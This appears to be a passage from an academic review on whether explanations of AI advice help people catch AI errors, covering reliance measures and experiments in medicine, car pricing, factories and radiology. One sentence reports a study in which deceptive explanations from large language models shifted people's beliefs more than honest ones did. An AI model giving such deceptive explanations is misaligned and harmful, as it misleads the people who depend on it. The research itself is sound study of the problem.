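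A user can score higher while catching fewer errors. With the explanation that makes them readier to accept any answer, the user catches half as many errors but makes four more correct decisions. A user who accepted every answer without using any judgement would also score higher than one who had no explanation.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, explain why. Consider someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and adopts a fraction *a* of them at random. With a system that is right 75% of the time, their expected accuracy is

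0.75*a* + 0.25(1 − *a*) = 0.25 + 0.5*a*

This rises with *a*, so anything that makes such a person accept more advice will make them more accurate. The formula also gives a baseline for judging real users. The user without an explanation adopts 75 answers, 60 right and 15 wrong. Someone who adopted 75 at random would make 62.5 correct decisions on average, so this user's score of 70 shows some ability to detect errors.

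*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a similar idea to divide the loss from bad decisions into two parts. One part comes from relying on the system too much or too little overall, and the other from failing to distinguish the cases where the system does better from those where the person does. The user without an explanation adopts as many answers as are right, so their overall level of reliance is not the problem. Their 30 mistakes come from adopting 15 wrong answers and rejecting 15 right ones.

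The distinction matters for real experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

#### Counting only disagreements

Schemmer and colleagues object that the two rates can mislead, because a user who agrees with a system may not have relied on it. They ask people to answer before seeing the advice, and count only the cases where that first answer is the opposite of the system's.

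Suppose the user without an explanation had already reached 50 of the system's 75 right answers alone. The other 25 contradicted the user's own answers, and the user switched in 10 of those cases. Suppose also that when the system was wrong, the user's first answer was right 12 times, and the user stuck to it 10 times. Schemmer and colleagues' two measures are then:

relative AI reliance = 10/25 = 40%

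relative self-reliance = 10/12 = 83%

The original rates show that the user adopted 80% of the system's right answers and overrode only 40% of its wrong ones, which suggests a person who accepts advice too easily. The new rates, which describe the same 100 decisions, suggest a person who seldom lets the system correct them. In the 13 remaining cases where the system was wrong, the user had made the same mistake, so the advice gave them no reason to think again.

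Schoeffer and colleagues note that this method starts with an independent judgement, which many real decisions do not, and that people may cling to that judgement afterwards. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten used the overall rates, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measures, and two assessed whether the system's influence had made people's decisions better or worse. Results from different studies are therefore often hard to compare.

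Schemmer and colleagues also call reliance appropriate only if the person and the system together outperform what either does alone. The user in the example would have made 62 correct decisions alone, and the system made 75, so their joint score of 70 falls short. Both explanations that raise the score to 78 would meet the standard, although only one helps the user catch more errors.

### The argument in three premises

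Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, describe the hope behind much research on explanations. If people can see how a system arrived at its advice, they should be able to tell when to trust it. Schemmer and colleagues give a version of the same idea, in which a user notices that an explanation violates some basic rule of the task and so rejects the advice. Applied to sensemaking, the argument runs as follows:

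1. A user who has made sense of an output has a true account of its basis.
2. A true account of an output's basis shows whether the output is right.
3. A user who can tell whether an output is right will act on that knowledge.
4. Therefore, a user who has made sense of an output will use it correctly.

The conclusion follows from the premises and needs all of them. A clinician may still use the score wrongly if the account is false, if it is true but leaves the matter open, or if the clinician has no power to act.

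### Making sense without a true account

If people settle for a plausible explanation, as Weick held, they can make sense of an output with a false one. Kaur and colleagues imagine a radiologist who uses software to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. A saliency map highlights areas inside the lungs, which seem a reasonable basis for the diagnosis. It also highlights marks near the edges of the image, which reflect how the hospital took the picture and happen to correlate with the disease. A radiologist who notices these marks might suppose that the patient was coughing and could not keep still. That explanation fits everything on the screen, but it would lead the radiologist to dismiss evidence that the model relies on an irrelevant cue. The scene is invented, but earlier research had found that a real model used such marks.

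#### Empty explanations

Some experiments suggest that an explanation need not contain any information to give people a sense of understanding. The idea comes from a psychology experiment in which a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

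Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten read that the app would use the mother's details to calculate her needs for calories and nutrients, and saw how certain it was of each recommendation. The results, out of ten people in each group, were:

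| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they had understood how the app processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups are too small for firm conclusions, and all the participants had a background in information technology. Choosing the salad was not clearly a mistake, because the mother was willing to eat it if the alternatives would slow her weight loss too much. But the result on understanding counts directly against the premise that people who have made sense of an output have a true account of it. Of the 20 people who saw an explanation of either kind, 14 felt they had understood the processing. None of them had a true account of it, because the app was a mock-up with simulated recommendations, and even the informative explanations described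 calculations it did not perform.

Other experiments show that people do respond to what explanations contain. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge, with help from an AI system, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants saw bogus explanations, meant to be plausible but not matching the system's workings. These participants were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

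These results limit what one can conclude from the nutrition app, but they do not show that the premise is true. Nourani and colleagues' participants reacted to how meaningful the explanations seemed, regardless of how accurate the classifier had been. They were responding to plausibility, and a false explanation can be highly plausible. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies showing that people tend to believe long, plausible-sounding written explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

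#### The illusion of understanding

True information can also leave people wrongly believing that they understand a model. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they understand things like bicycles and crossbows, and lower their estimate when asked to explain how they work. This illusion of explanatory depth can arise because people mistake knowing the names of a thing's parts for knowing how the parts work together.

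Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read SHAP attributions. They ran one study with 40 participants observed by a researcher and another with 107 people recruited online, none of whom had technical expertise in AI. Participants acted as private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. The table's shading showed how much each detail about the borrower had contributed to the prediction. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested their understanding.

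The attributions make this mistake easy. The model was a random forest of 100 decision trees, in which the effect of one input can depend on the others. An attribution shows how much a bad credit record added to one borrower's risk, but the same record might add much less for a borrower with a different level of education. Someone who has read several attributions knows which inputs the model uses and may believe they also know how it combines them. They discover their mistake only when they have to work through a new case.

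Technical training does not prevent such errors. Chromik and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Harmanpreet Kaur, later the lead author of *Sensible AI*, and others observed data scientists and machine learning engineers using interpretability tools. The participants took the tools' charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. The charts seemed to encourage quick judgements instead of analysis. Even people who build models therefore cannot assume that their account is true just because a chart makes sense to them.

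#### A stricter meaning of sensemaking

Defenders of the premise could reply that none of these people had really made sense of the output. For Klein, sensemaking includes questioning a frame when the data don't fit it, and the radiologist who invents a coughing patient has stopped doing that. If "making sense" means reaching an explanation that survives serious testing, that explanation will more often be true.

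This reply makes the premise more credible but less useful. Users cannot tell from their own sense of understanding whether they have met the stricter standard, as the 14 people with the nutrition app show. They also need reliable information to test their account of a model against, so somebody has to check the explanation's faithfulness first. The stricter premise thus describes a goal that designers must work towards, and they cannot assume that users have reached it whenever an explanation satisfies them.

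### True accounts of wrong outputs

Suppose a clinician has a true account of the 80% sepsis score and knows how much fever, low blood pressure and the ward code each contributed. The account explains how the model got from its inputs to its output, but it doesn't show that the inputs were correct. If a nurse measured the patient's blood pressure with a cuff that was too large, the reading may have been too low. The model's calculation would still be correct and the account of it true, but with a correct reading the score would have been 35%.

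A true account of how a model reached its answer can also make a wrong answer look well founded. Fok and Weld describe a classifier that labels a film review as positive and highlights the words that most influenced the label. Those words praise the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to complain about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. Someone who reads only the highlighted words sees good evidence for the wrong label.

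Users can make the reverse mistake when a model gives the right answer for a bad reason. Suppose the hospital treats patients with a score above 70%. A clinician sees that the ward code contributed 18 points, knows that the ward's purpose has changed, and subtracts them. The score drops to 62%, and the clinician withholds treatment from a patient who does have sepsis. The criticism of the model was justified, but it led to under-reliance. Fok and Weld add that even users who avoid this mistake gain little, because after dismissing the model's reasons they still have to work out the answer from scratch.

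#### Errors that no account can reveal

Some errors would remain even if the inputs were correct and the model used them well. The sepsis model has only three yes-or-no inputs, so every patient with a fever, low blood pressure and the ward code gets the same score for the same reasons. Suppose 80 out of 100 such patients have sepsis, as the score predicts. A true account of how the model reached its score would be the same for all 100, so nobody could use it to tell the 80 who need treatment from the 20 who don't.

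Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people may recognise, from random errors, which do not. If all of a system's errors were random, a user would do best to follow it every time if it was more accurate than they were, and never otherwise. Judging each case separately helps only when some errors are systematic. The sepsis model's mistakes on a ward that has changed its purpose are systematic. Its errors on the 20 patients who happen not to have sepsis are random given its three inputs, though a further test might distinguish some of those patients.

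Fok and Weld see this as a reason to change the definition of appropriate reliance. They imagine two loan applicants with identical records. The system predicts that neither is likely to default, but one later does. On the usual definition, the lender should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, although nothing distinguished the applicants at the time. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when people follow the system wherever they can expect it to do better than they would. Someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, and their reliance is still appropriate if the system makes one of its rare errors.

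This makes the link between true accounts and correct use easier to defend. An account would no longer have to show whether the output is right, only whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right about this patient. For example, a clinician who knows that the model uses an outdated ward code has reason to expect it to do badly on that ward. But the change also creates a problem for advocates of explanation. If appropriate reliance depends on expected performance, a user with good records of the system's past accuracy may be able to rely on the system appropriately without any account of the output's basis.

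#### What a true account adds to other knowledge

The best reply to these objections is that users can judge an output by combining the account with what they already know and what they can find out. A clinician who learns that low blood pressure accounts for the difference between 35% and 80% knows that the pressure is worth measuring again. Fok and Weld mention a system that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a flaw in the scan outside the lung. A doctor who sees this has good reason to doubt the diagnosis, though the patient may have cancer anyway.

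Users can therefore often learn from a true account what to check, and sometimes that the stated grounds for an output are bad, but they can seldom learn from it whether the output is right. One exception is a path drawn through a maze, which anyone can follow to see whether it reaches the exit. A clinician given a list of reasons for a sepsis score must still assess the patient to judge whether the score is right.

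In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system also used its explanations slightly more often in their decisions. People who used the underlying evidence more often reported relying on the system less. These are correlations, so it's unclear whether examining the evidence made people sceptical or sceptical people examined it more.

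### Knowing better and not acting on it

A clinician may measure the blood pressure again, find it normal and conclude that the patient probably doesn't have sepsis, but still give antibiotics. The argument assumes that people act on what they know, but their working conditions can prevent this.

The most obvious obstacle is time. If a ward receives 30 alerts in a shift and each takes four minutes to check, checking them all takes two hours, so staff who could identify the wrong alerts may not have time to do so. Raees and Papangelis report that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They are less likely to over-rely on AI when a mistake could mean sending an unprofessional email to their boss than when they are judging the sentiment of a tweet. High stakes therefore help, but they don't give staff more time. People may also save their effort for advice they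 dislike. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes, citing earlier work, that agreeing with a system's conclusion can make people scrutinise its reasoning less.

Incentives can also lead people to act against their beliefs. Suppose the hospital investigates every missed case of sepsis but never asks about unnecessary antibiotics. A clinician then takes a personal risk by overriding a high score but not by following it, and may decide to treat even when fairly sure that the score is wrong. Kaur and colleagues describe an imaginary police officer who monitors software that predicts where crimes will happen. After several arrests in one neighbourhood, superiors praise the officer, who cites the software's explanations to justify the choice of area. The next day, after seeing public outrage about another arrest there, the officer writes that the predictions are not always right. The praise and the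 outrage influenced the officer's reports, although neither was evidence of the software's accuracy.

Not every decision to follow doubtful advice is a mistake. If missing a case of sepsis does nine times as much harm as treating a healthy patient, treatment is the better choice whenever

9 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of sepsis. This holds for any *p* above 10%. A clinician who corrects the blood pressure reading and arrives at a risk of 35% should therefore still treat, even though the patient probably does not have sepsis. If the patient turns out to be healthy, a researcher who counts right and wrong answers would record this as over-reliance. The two rates treat all errors as equally bad, so they can misclassify sensible caution when the costs are so unequal.

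Organisational rules may leave users no choice. A hospital could require staff to start treatment within an hour for any patient who scores above 70%, unless a consultant agrees otherwise. A nurse who knows that the ward code is out of date could explain why a score is too high and still have to follow it. People affected by a model's output can face similar limits. Kaur and colleagues discuss a model developed with American data to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and later used in Thailand. Patients there were used to waiting four or five weeks for a result. With the model, they could learn on the day of the test that they needed to see a specialist, and those from small towns might not have set aside time to travel to a city. Explaining the result better would not have solved that problem.

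Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that these are faults in the hospital, not in the explanation. Managers can hire more staff, investigate unnecessary treatment as well as missed cases, and let nurses challenge a score. When people are free to act, knowing that an answer is wrong is usually enough for them to reject it, as when a shopper realises that a review is fake.

But this makes the argument depend on conditions that the designers of explanations rarely control. Existing experiments also provide little evidence about those conditions. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, mostly laypeople or crowd workers, and seven studies simulated the AI system. Such participants do not risk a malpractice claim when they override a score, and no hospital protocol binds them. More freedom also does not always lead to better decisions. If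 nurses' doubts about the score are usually mistaken, a rule that makes them follow it will prevent more errors than it causes.

### What survives of the argument

The objections compound one another. Suppose users make sense of all 25 wrong answers in the earlier example but have a true account of only 20. If the account gives them adequate grounds for doubt in 10 of those 20 cases, and they have the time and authority to act in 8 of those 10, the explanation has helped them catch 8 of the 25 errors. These invented numbers show how users could miss most errors even if they all find the explanation clear.

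An explanation does at least make correct use more likely when it gives a user true information that bears on whether the output is right, and when that user has the knowledge, time and authority to act on it. A note that the ward has changed its purpose could meet these conditions for an experienced doctor on that ward. A paragraph on how infection causes fever would probably not, because it applies equally to right and wrong scores.

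Under this claim, the information need not be about the model. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation that doesn't match the model's reasoning can still help if it lets the user check the answer. A chatbot may help in this way by reminding the clinician that fever is common after surgery, whether or not the score took the operation into account. The explanation must still be faithful to the model when the user's decision depends on what the model did, as with the ward code.

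Whether users feel that they understand is also irrelevant to the claim. People commonly felt this even after reading a circular explanation, that an algorithm needed their details because the details were necessary for the algorithm. To test the claim, researchers have to include wrong outputs and compare how often people override them with and without the explanation. They also have to check that the explanation doesn't just make people override all outputs more often.

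## What happened when people used explained outputs

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) included wrong advice on purpose in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment on the prices of used cars.

### Pricing used cars

The participants were 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars, but not professionally. Each looked at 16 listings with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers beforehand. The advice came from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1. For each car, the researchers asked the model for separate assessments based on the photographs, the specifications, and everything together. The last of these served as the overall advice.

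All participants saw the overall advice, but what else they saw depended on which of four groups of 60 they were in. The advice was right for 12 of the 16 cars. The researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether the photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed or disagreed, which made agreement unrelated to whether the advice was correct.

| What participants saw besides the overall advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
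|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| The two separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| A written explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Separate assessments, with an explanation of each | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The gains of 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points from explanations came from people following correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, which was not a significant difference. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction, but it gives no evidence that explanations helped people catch errors.

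The group that saw the most followed right advice 9.6 percentage points more often than the group that saw the least, and overrode wrong advice 8.4 points less often. The two changes are nearly equal in size, as they would be if people had simply become more willing to accept any advice. Accuracy improved because most of the advice was right. Someone who accepted all of it would have been correct 75% of the time, which is more than any group averaged.

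When the two assessments agreed, showing them separately led people to follow right advice 80.0% of the time instead of 70.8%, but to override wrong advice only 25.0% of the time instead of 37.5%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. Mishra and colleagues point out that both assessments came from the same model and could share its mistakes. The agreement was therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would have been, but participants seem to have treated it as confirmation.

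Participants never learned which of their decisions were correct, so they could not discover that agreement was uninformative. In a real system, disagreement might well signal error, and people might learn to use it. The experiment shows that agreement can reassure people without good reason, but not that they would ignore disagreement when it did signal error.

### Earlier experiments and their averages

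Bansal, Wu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2021, in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* They studied whether explanations help a person and an AI system achieve "complementary performance", meaning they do better together than either does alone. The tasks used questions from the American law school admission test and reviews of beers and books. Some participants saw the AI's confidence, and others saw explanations of its top answer or its top two. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

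In one task in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan and colleagues asked people to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Some saw an AI's prediction, and others saw the prediction with a rule that explained it. Predictions made people more accurate, but adding explanations had no significant effect. Alufaisan and colleagues note that without the group who saw unexplained predictions, they would probably have credited the explanations with the whole improvement.

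Single experiments like these can mislead, so several researchers have pooled the results in meta-analyses. To compare experiments that measured different things, they divide the difference between two groups by the spread of individual scores:

standardised difference = (average with explanations − average without) / standard deviation

In the used-car experiment, explanations raised participants' average score by 2.9 percentage points. The standard deviation of scores was 11.5 points, so the standardised difference was about 0.25.

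In an early meta-analysis, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) combined the results of nine articles. People using AI that came with explanations did 0.59 standard deviations better than people with no AI. But in the 11 comparisons between explained and unexplained AI, the average difference was only 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). Schemmer and colleagues report no added benefit because that interval includes zero, but it also includes the gain of 0.25 from the used-car experiment. They also counted displays of the AI's confidence as explanations, so their average covers more than accounts of why the AI gave its answer.

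Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, analysed 27 articles, with 7,706 participants in the comparison between explained and unexplained AI. On average, people performed slightly better when the AI's outputs were explained. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. Haag found no significant difference in performance between attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals (descriptions of a change to the input that would alter the output).

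*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better. Whether the AI gave explanations had no significant effect on either result. This evidence about explanations is less direct than a comparison within one experiment, because studies with explanations may differ from studies without them in many other ways.

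Whether people or the AI were better at the task did matter. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same design for different tasks. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%, but people with the AI were right only 69% of the time. At classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI alone 73%, but together they reached 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

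Most of the systems in these 106 experiments did not use generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a second meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction. The overall pattern was the same. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

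This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This is the most favourable result for explanations in any of these meta-analyses, and it comes from the most recent systems. But the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory because they tested many factors separately and did not correct for the number of tests. The result also doesn't show that explanations helped people catch errors, since people could have improved by accepting more advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were.

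### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from studies of professionals. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues objected that earlier experiments had mostly used laypeople or artificial tasks. They ran one experiment in a factory in 2021 and another with radiologists in 2024.

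The factory was a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland. Forty-eight workers, with an average of 13.8 years of experience, each inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. They had 35 minutes, a time limit similar to the one in their jobs. Beside each image they saw a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from 0 to 100, with scores below 90 suggesting a defect. About half the workers also saw a heatmap highlighting the areas the AI had flagged as possibly defective. Both groups saw the same scores.

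The 113 radiologists, all working in the United States, did a similar task. They looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. All of them saw a score, and some also saw a heatmap of the areas that had most affected it.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
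| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards that a worker rejects and the share of faultless boards that the worker approves. It prevents a worker from scoring well by approving every board when most are faultless.

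In the factory, heatmaps helped workers in the way advocates of explanations had hoped. Workers with heatmaps followed right predictions more often and also overruled more of the wrong ones, so they had not just become more willing to accept the AI's judgement. Of these workers, 73.1% did better than the AI did alone. Workers with heatmaps took about five seconds per board, no longer than those without.

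The radiologists benefited differently. Those with heatmaps and those without both found 90.4% of the lesions, so the improvement in balanced accuracy must have come from the X-rays without lesions. The figures imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of these with heatmaps and 68% without. Fewer false alarms would spare patients further scans. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions, a change in the same direction as in the used-car experiment. Senoner and colleagues conclude that explanations helped in both settings because people more often followed right predictions and overruled wrong ones. Their figures show more overruling of wrong predictions only in the factory.

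Even the factory result on wrong predictions depends on very few cases. The AI's published accuracy implies that it misjudged only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. The factory percentages correspond to 15 misses in 110 opportunities to correct the AI among the 22 workers without heatmaps, and 4 in 130 among the 26 workers with them. The difference was large and statistically significant, but errors on other boards might have been harder to spot. In both experiments, about 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion, a higher share than these professionals would normally see.

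Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians a harder test by including deliberately biased AI models, along with explanations. Senoner and colleagues cite this study and report that explanations improved accuracy in it by 1.5 percentage points compared with unexplained AI. They suggest the gain was smaller than their own because seeing biased models had reduced the clinicians' trust. That is possible, though clinicians could also reasonably trust a system less after seeing it make systematic mistakes. The average gain does not show whether the explanations helped anyone notice the bias.

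### Examples with and without the right answers

Showing people similar cases is a common alternative to heatmaps and attributions. Two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether this helps people reject wrong advice, perhaps because their examples differed in content.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies. The participants were highly educated, and most had experience with machine learning. Attributions did not make their decisions more accurate than having no AI, and led them to accept more wrong predictions. When the explanation instead showed two similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the right answer for each, people accepted fewer wrong predictions and did better than they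 or the AI did alone.

Chen and colleagues used participants' comments to identify three reasons people overrode the AI. Some already had a strong opinion about the answer, some noticed that an explanation gave weight to something they considered irrelevant, and others concluded that the AI was unreliable for cases like the one they were judging. Examples particularly helped people reach this last conclusion, and they interfered less with people's own thinking than attributions did. The sample was very small and the statistical analysis was exploratory, so participants' reasons may be more informative than the size of the effect.

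*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) reports a larger experiment in which 274 people identified birds in 12 photographs. Participants named the species, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. One group saw no explanation. The others saw SHAP attributions that highlighted parts of the photograph, two similar photographs from the training data, or both. The table uses the measures of reliance that count only cases where either the participant's first answer or the AI's advice was correct, but not both.

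| Explanation | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Attributions | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Attributions and examples | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

No kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate than unexplained advice did. Examples made them more willing to switch to correct advice than attributions did, but people who saw examples were also more likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one than people who saw no explanation.

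In a second task, participants had to guess the AI's answer for four new photographs using only the explanation. When the AI was wrong, people who saw good examples were 33.6 percentage points more accurate than people who saw good attributions. Examples therefore helped people anticipate the AI's mistakes, but not resist them when making their own decisions. Similarly, in the apartment experiments, people who saw a small model's weights became better at predicting its output but not at pricing apartments.

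Chen and colleagues' examples included the right answers, whereas Casolin and colleagues left out all labels so that examples would contain about the same information as attributions. If a sepsis model shows a clinician two earlier patients with similar records, the clinician learns that the model was trained on similar patients. If it also shows that both patients had high scores and neither had sepsis, the clinician has a reason to doubt the current patient's score. The two studies also differ in other respects, including the task and the participants, so only an experiment that varied the labels alone could confirm that the labels made the difference.

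### What separates successes from failures

Expertise alone does not seem to determine whether explanations help. The largest improvement occurred among experienced factory workers, whose balanced accuracy rose by 7.7 points with heatmaps, but when Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with untrained people on a crowdworking site, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. The radiologists had as much experience as the factory workers but did not become better at overruling the AI. Expertise seems to help people catch errors whether or not they see explanations. In the used-car experiment, for example, participants who knew more about cars overrode wrong advice more often. But explanations won't necessarily help experts more, and in the bird experiment the harmful effect of examples appeared mainly among people who were good at the task.

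Whether explanations help people depends largely on the task. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps, a family of explanations that includes heatmaps. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without maps, 26 found a benefit in at least one condition, 14 found harm and 33 found no effect. These numbers overlap because one study could have several outcomes, and they don't measure the size of the effects. The review included studies of any quality, and only about half reported a statistical analysis of people's performance.

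Müller found a clearer pattern after separating tasks about the AI from tasks about the image. The maps often helped people find out whether a model relied on something it shouldn't, such as a caption or a background, and were most useful when the model was wrong. They seldom helped people classify the image themselves, even when the images were difficult or the participants were experts. Any benefit in these tasks usually came when the model was right.

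This supports the earlier argument that disclosure helps inspectors more reliably than users. An engineer can use an attribution to find out which inputs influence the sepsis model's output. A clinician has to decide whether the patient has sepsis, and the attribution doesn't answer that question. However, Müller warns that even inspectors can misread saliency maps. In interviews, some AI experts stopped looking for further problems after finding an apparent one in a few examples.

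The factory experiment looks like an exception, since workers had to judge the boards and not the AI. Müller observes that saliency maps can be useful for locating something, and a missing component has a location. The workers' heatmaps marked places where a board seemed to differ from a faultless one. The screen also showed a faultless board, so a worker could compare the marked spot in both pictures to see whether a part was missing. The radiologists' heatmaps also marked a location, but a radiologist still had to decide whether a shadow there was a lesion, and had no picture of the same chest without one. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results, although the researchers did not test it.

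Some apparent successes also depend on what the researchers measured. Fok and Weld reviewed a group of earlier experiments in which people were more accurate with explained advice than with unexplained advice. People with explanations did not outperform the AI alone in any of these experiments, so the explanations may only have persuaded them to accept more of its advice. Fok and Weld also found experiments in which people with explanations did better than either they or the AI did alone, which is harder to explain by persuasion.

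Whether accepting more advice helped participants depended on the AI's accuracy. In the used-car experiment, the AI was right more often than participants were, so accepting more advice improved their scores. In the bird experiment, it was right in 7 of 12 cases (58%), about as often as participants were before they saw its advice. Accepting all of its advice would therefore not have helped them, and explanations did not improve their accuracy. Examples made people more willing to accept correct advice, so they might have looked like a success if researchers had run the bird experiment with a much better AI and measured only accuracy.

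### Few tests of explanations designed for sensemaking

Most of these experiments tested information taken from the model, such as attributions, heatmaps or the separate assessments of a car. Haag's meta-analysis covers attributions, counterfactuals and examples, and Müller's review covers only saliency maps. The evidence therefore mostly concerns displays of what a model did, which help users a little on average, with large differences between tasks. These studies provide much less evidence about explanations that start from what users need to interpret an output.

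Few researchers have tested how such explanations affect behaviour. Kaur and colleagues' proposals, Ehsan and Riedl's exercise on blind spots and the MIND-X study included no measure of people's decisions. Two exceptions are the warning about unusual layouts in the fourth apartment experiment and Chen and colleagues' examples with right answers, which resemble Kaur and colleagues' suggestion of showing clinicians similar patients with a different diagnosis. Both results are encouraging, but they are from before 2025, and the evidence on examples comes from only 26 people.

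The written explanations in the used-car experiment give reason for caution. After reading them, people followed more of the correct advice but caught no more of the errors. The explanations had some of the qualities recommended under the sensemaking view, since they used everyday language and referred to things a buyer cares about, such as the car's visible condition. But the researchers had not designed them around how buyers reason, and each explanation supported the assessment it accompanied.

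A direct test for the sepsis model would show the same scores to three groups of clinicians. One group would see no explanation, one would see attributions, and one would see a note on recent changes to the ward and the outcomes of similar patients. Some of the scores would have to be wrong, including some from the ward whose code misleads the model. If the note worked as the sensemaking view predicts, clinicians who read it would override more of the wrong scores than the other two groups, but no more of the right ones.

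## Explanations that let users check the answer

The factory workers in Zug could check a marked spot against a picture of a faultless board without knowing how the AI had found the spot. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer, and that explanations rarely improve decisions otherwise.

### A maze and a forecast

In Fok and Weld's main example, a person has to decide whether any path leads through a maze. If the AI only answers "yes", the person must either trust the answer or search the maze, in which case the answer saves no work. If the AI also draws a path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science similarly have solutions that are slow to find but quick to check.

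Easy checking can make even a poor system useful. Suppose an AI is right in a fraction *a* of cases, and a person working alone is right in a fraction *h*. If the person accepts every answer that passes the check and solves the remaining cases alone, their expected accuracy is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly, helped by an AI that is right on only 10%. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, their combined accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, or 82%.

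Explanations of forecasts don't let users check the answer. An AI that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend can list the defendant's age and previous convictions and show how much each contributed. Even an accurate list can't show whether the prediction is right, because the outcome hasn't happened yet and depends partly on things that no record contains. Users can only compare the AI's reasons with their own opinions, and they may mistake agreement for proof that the prediction is right.

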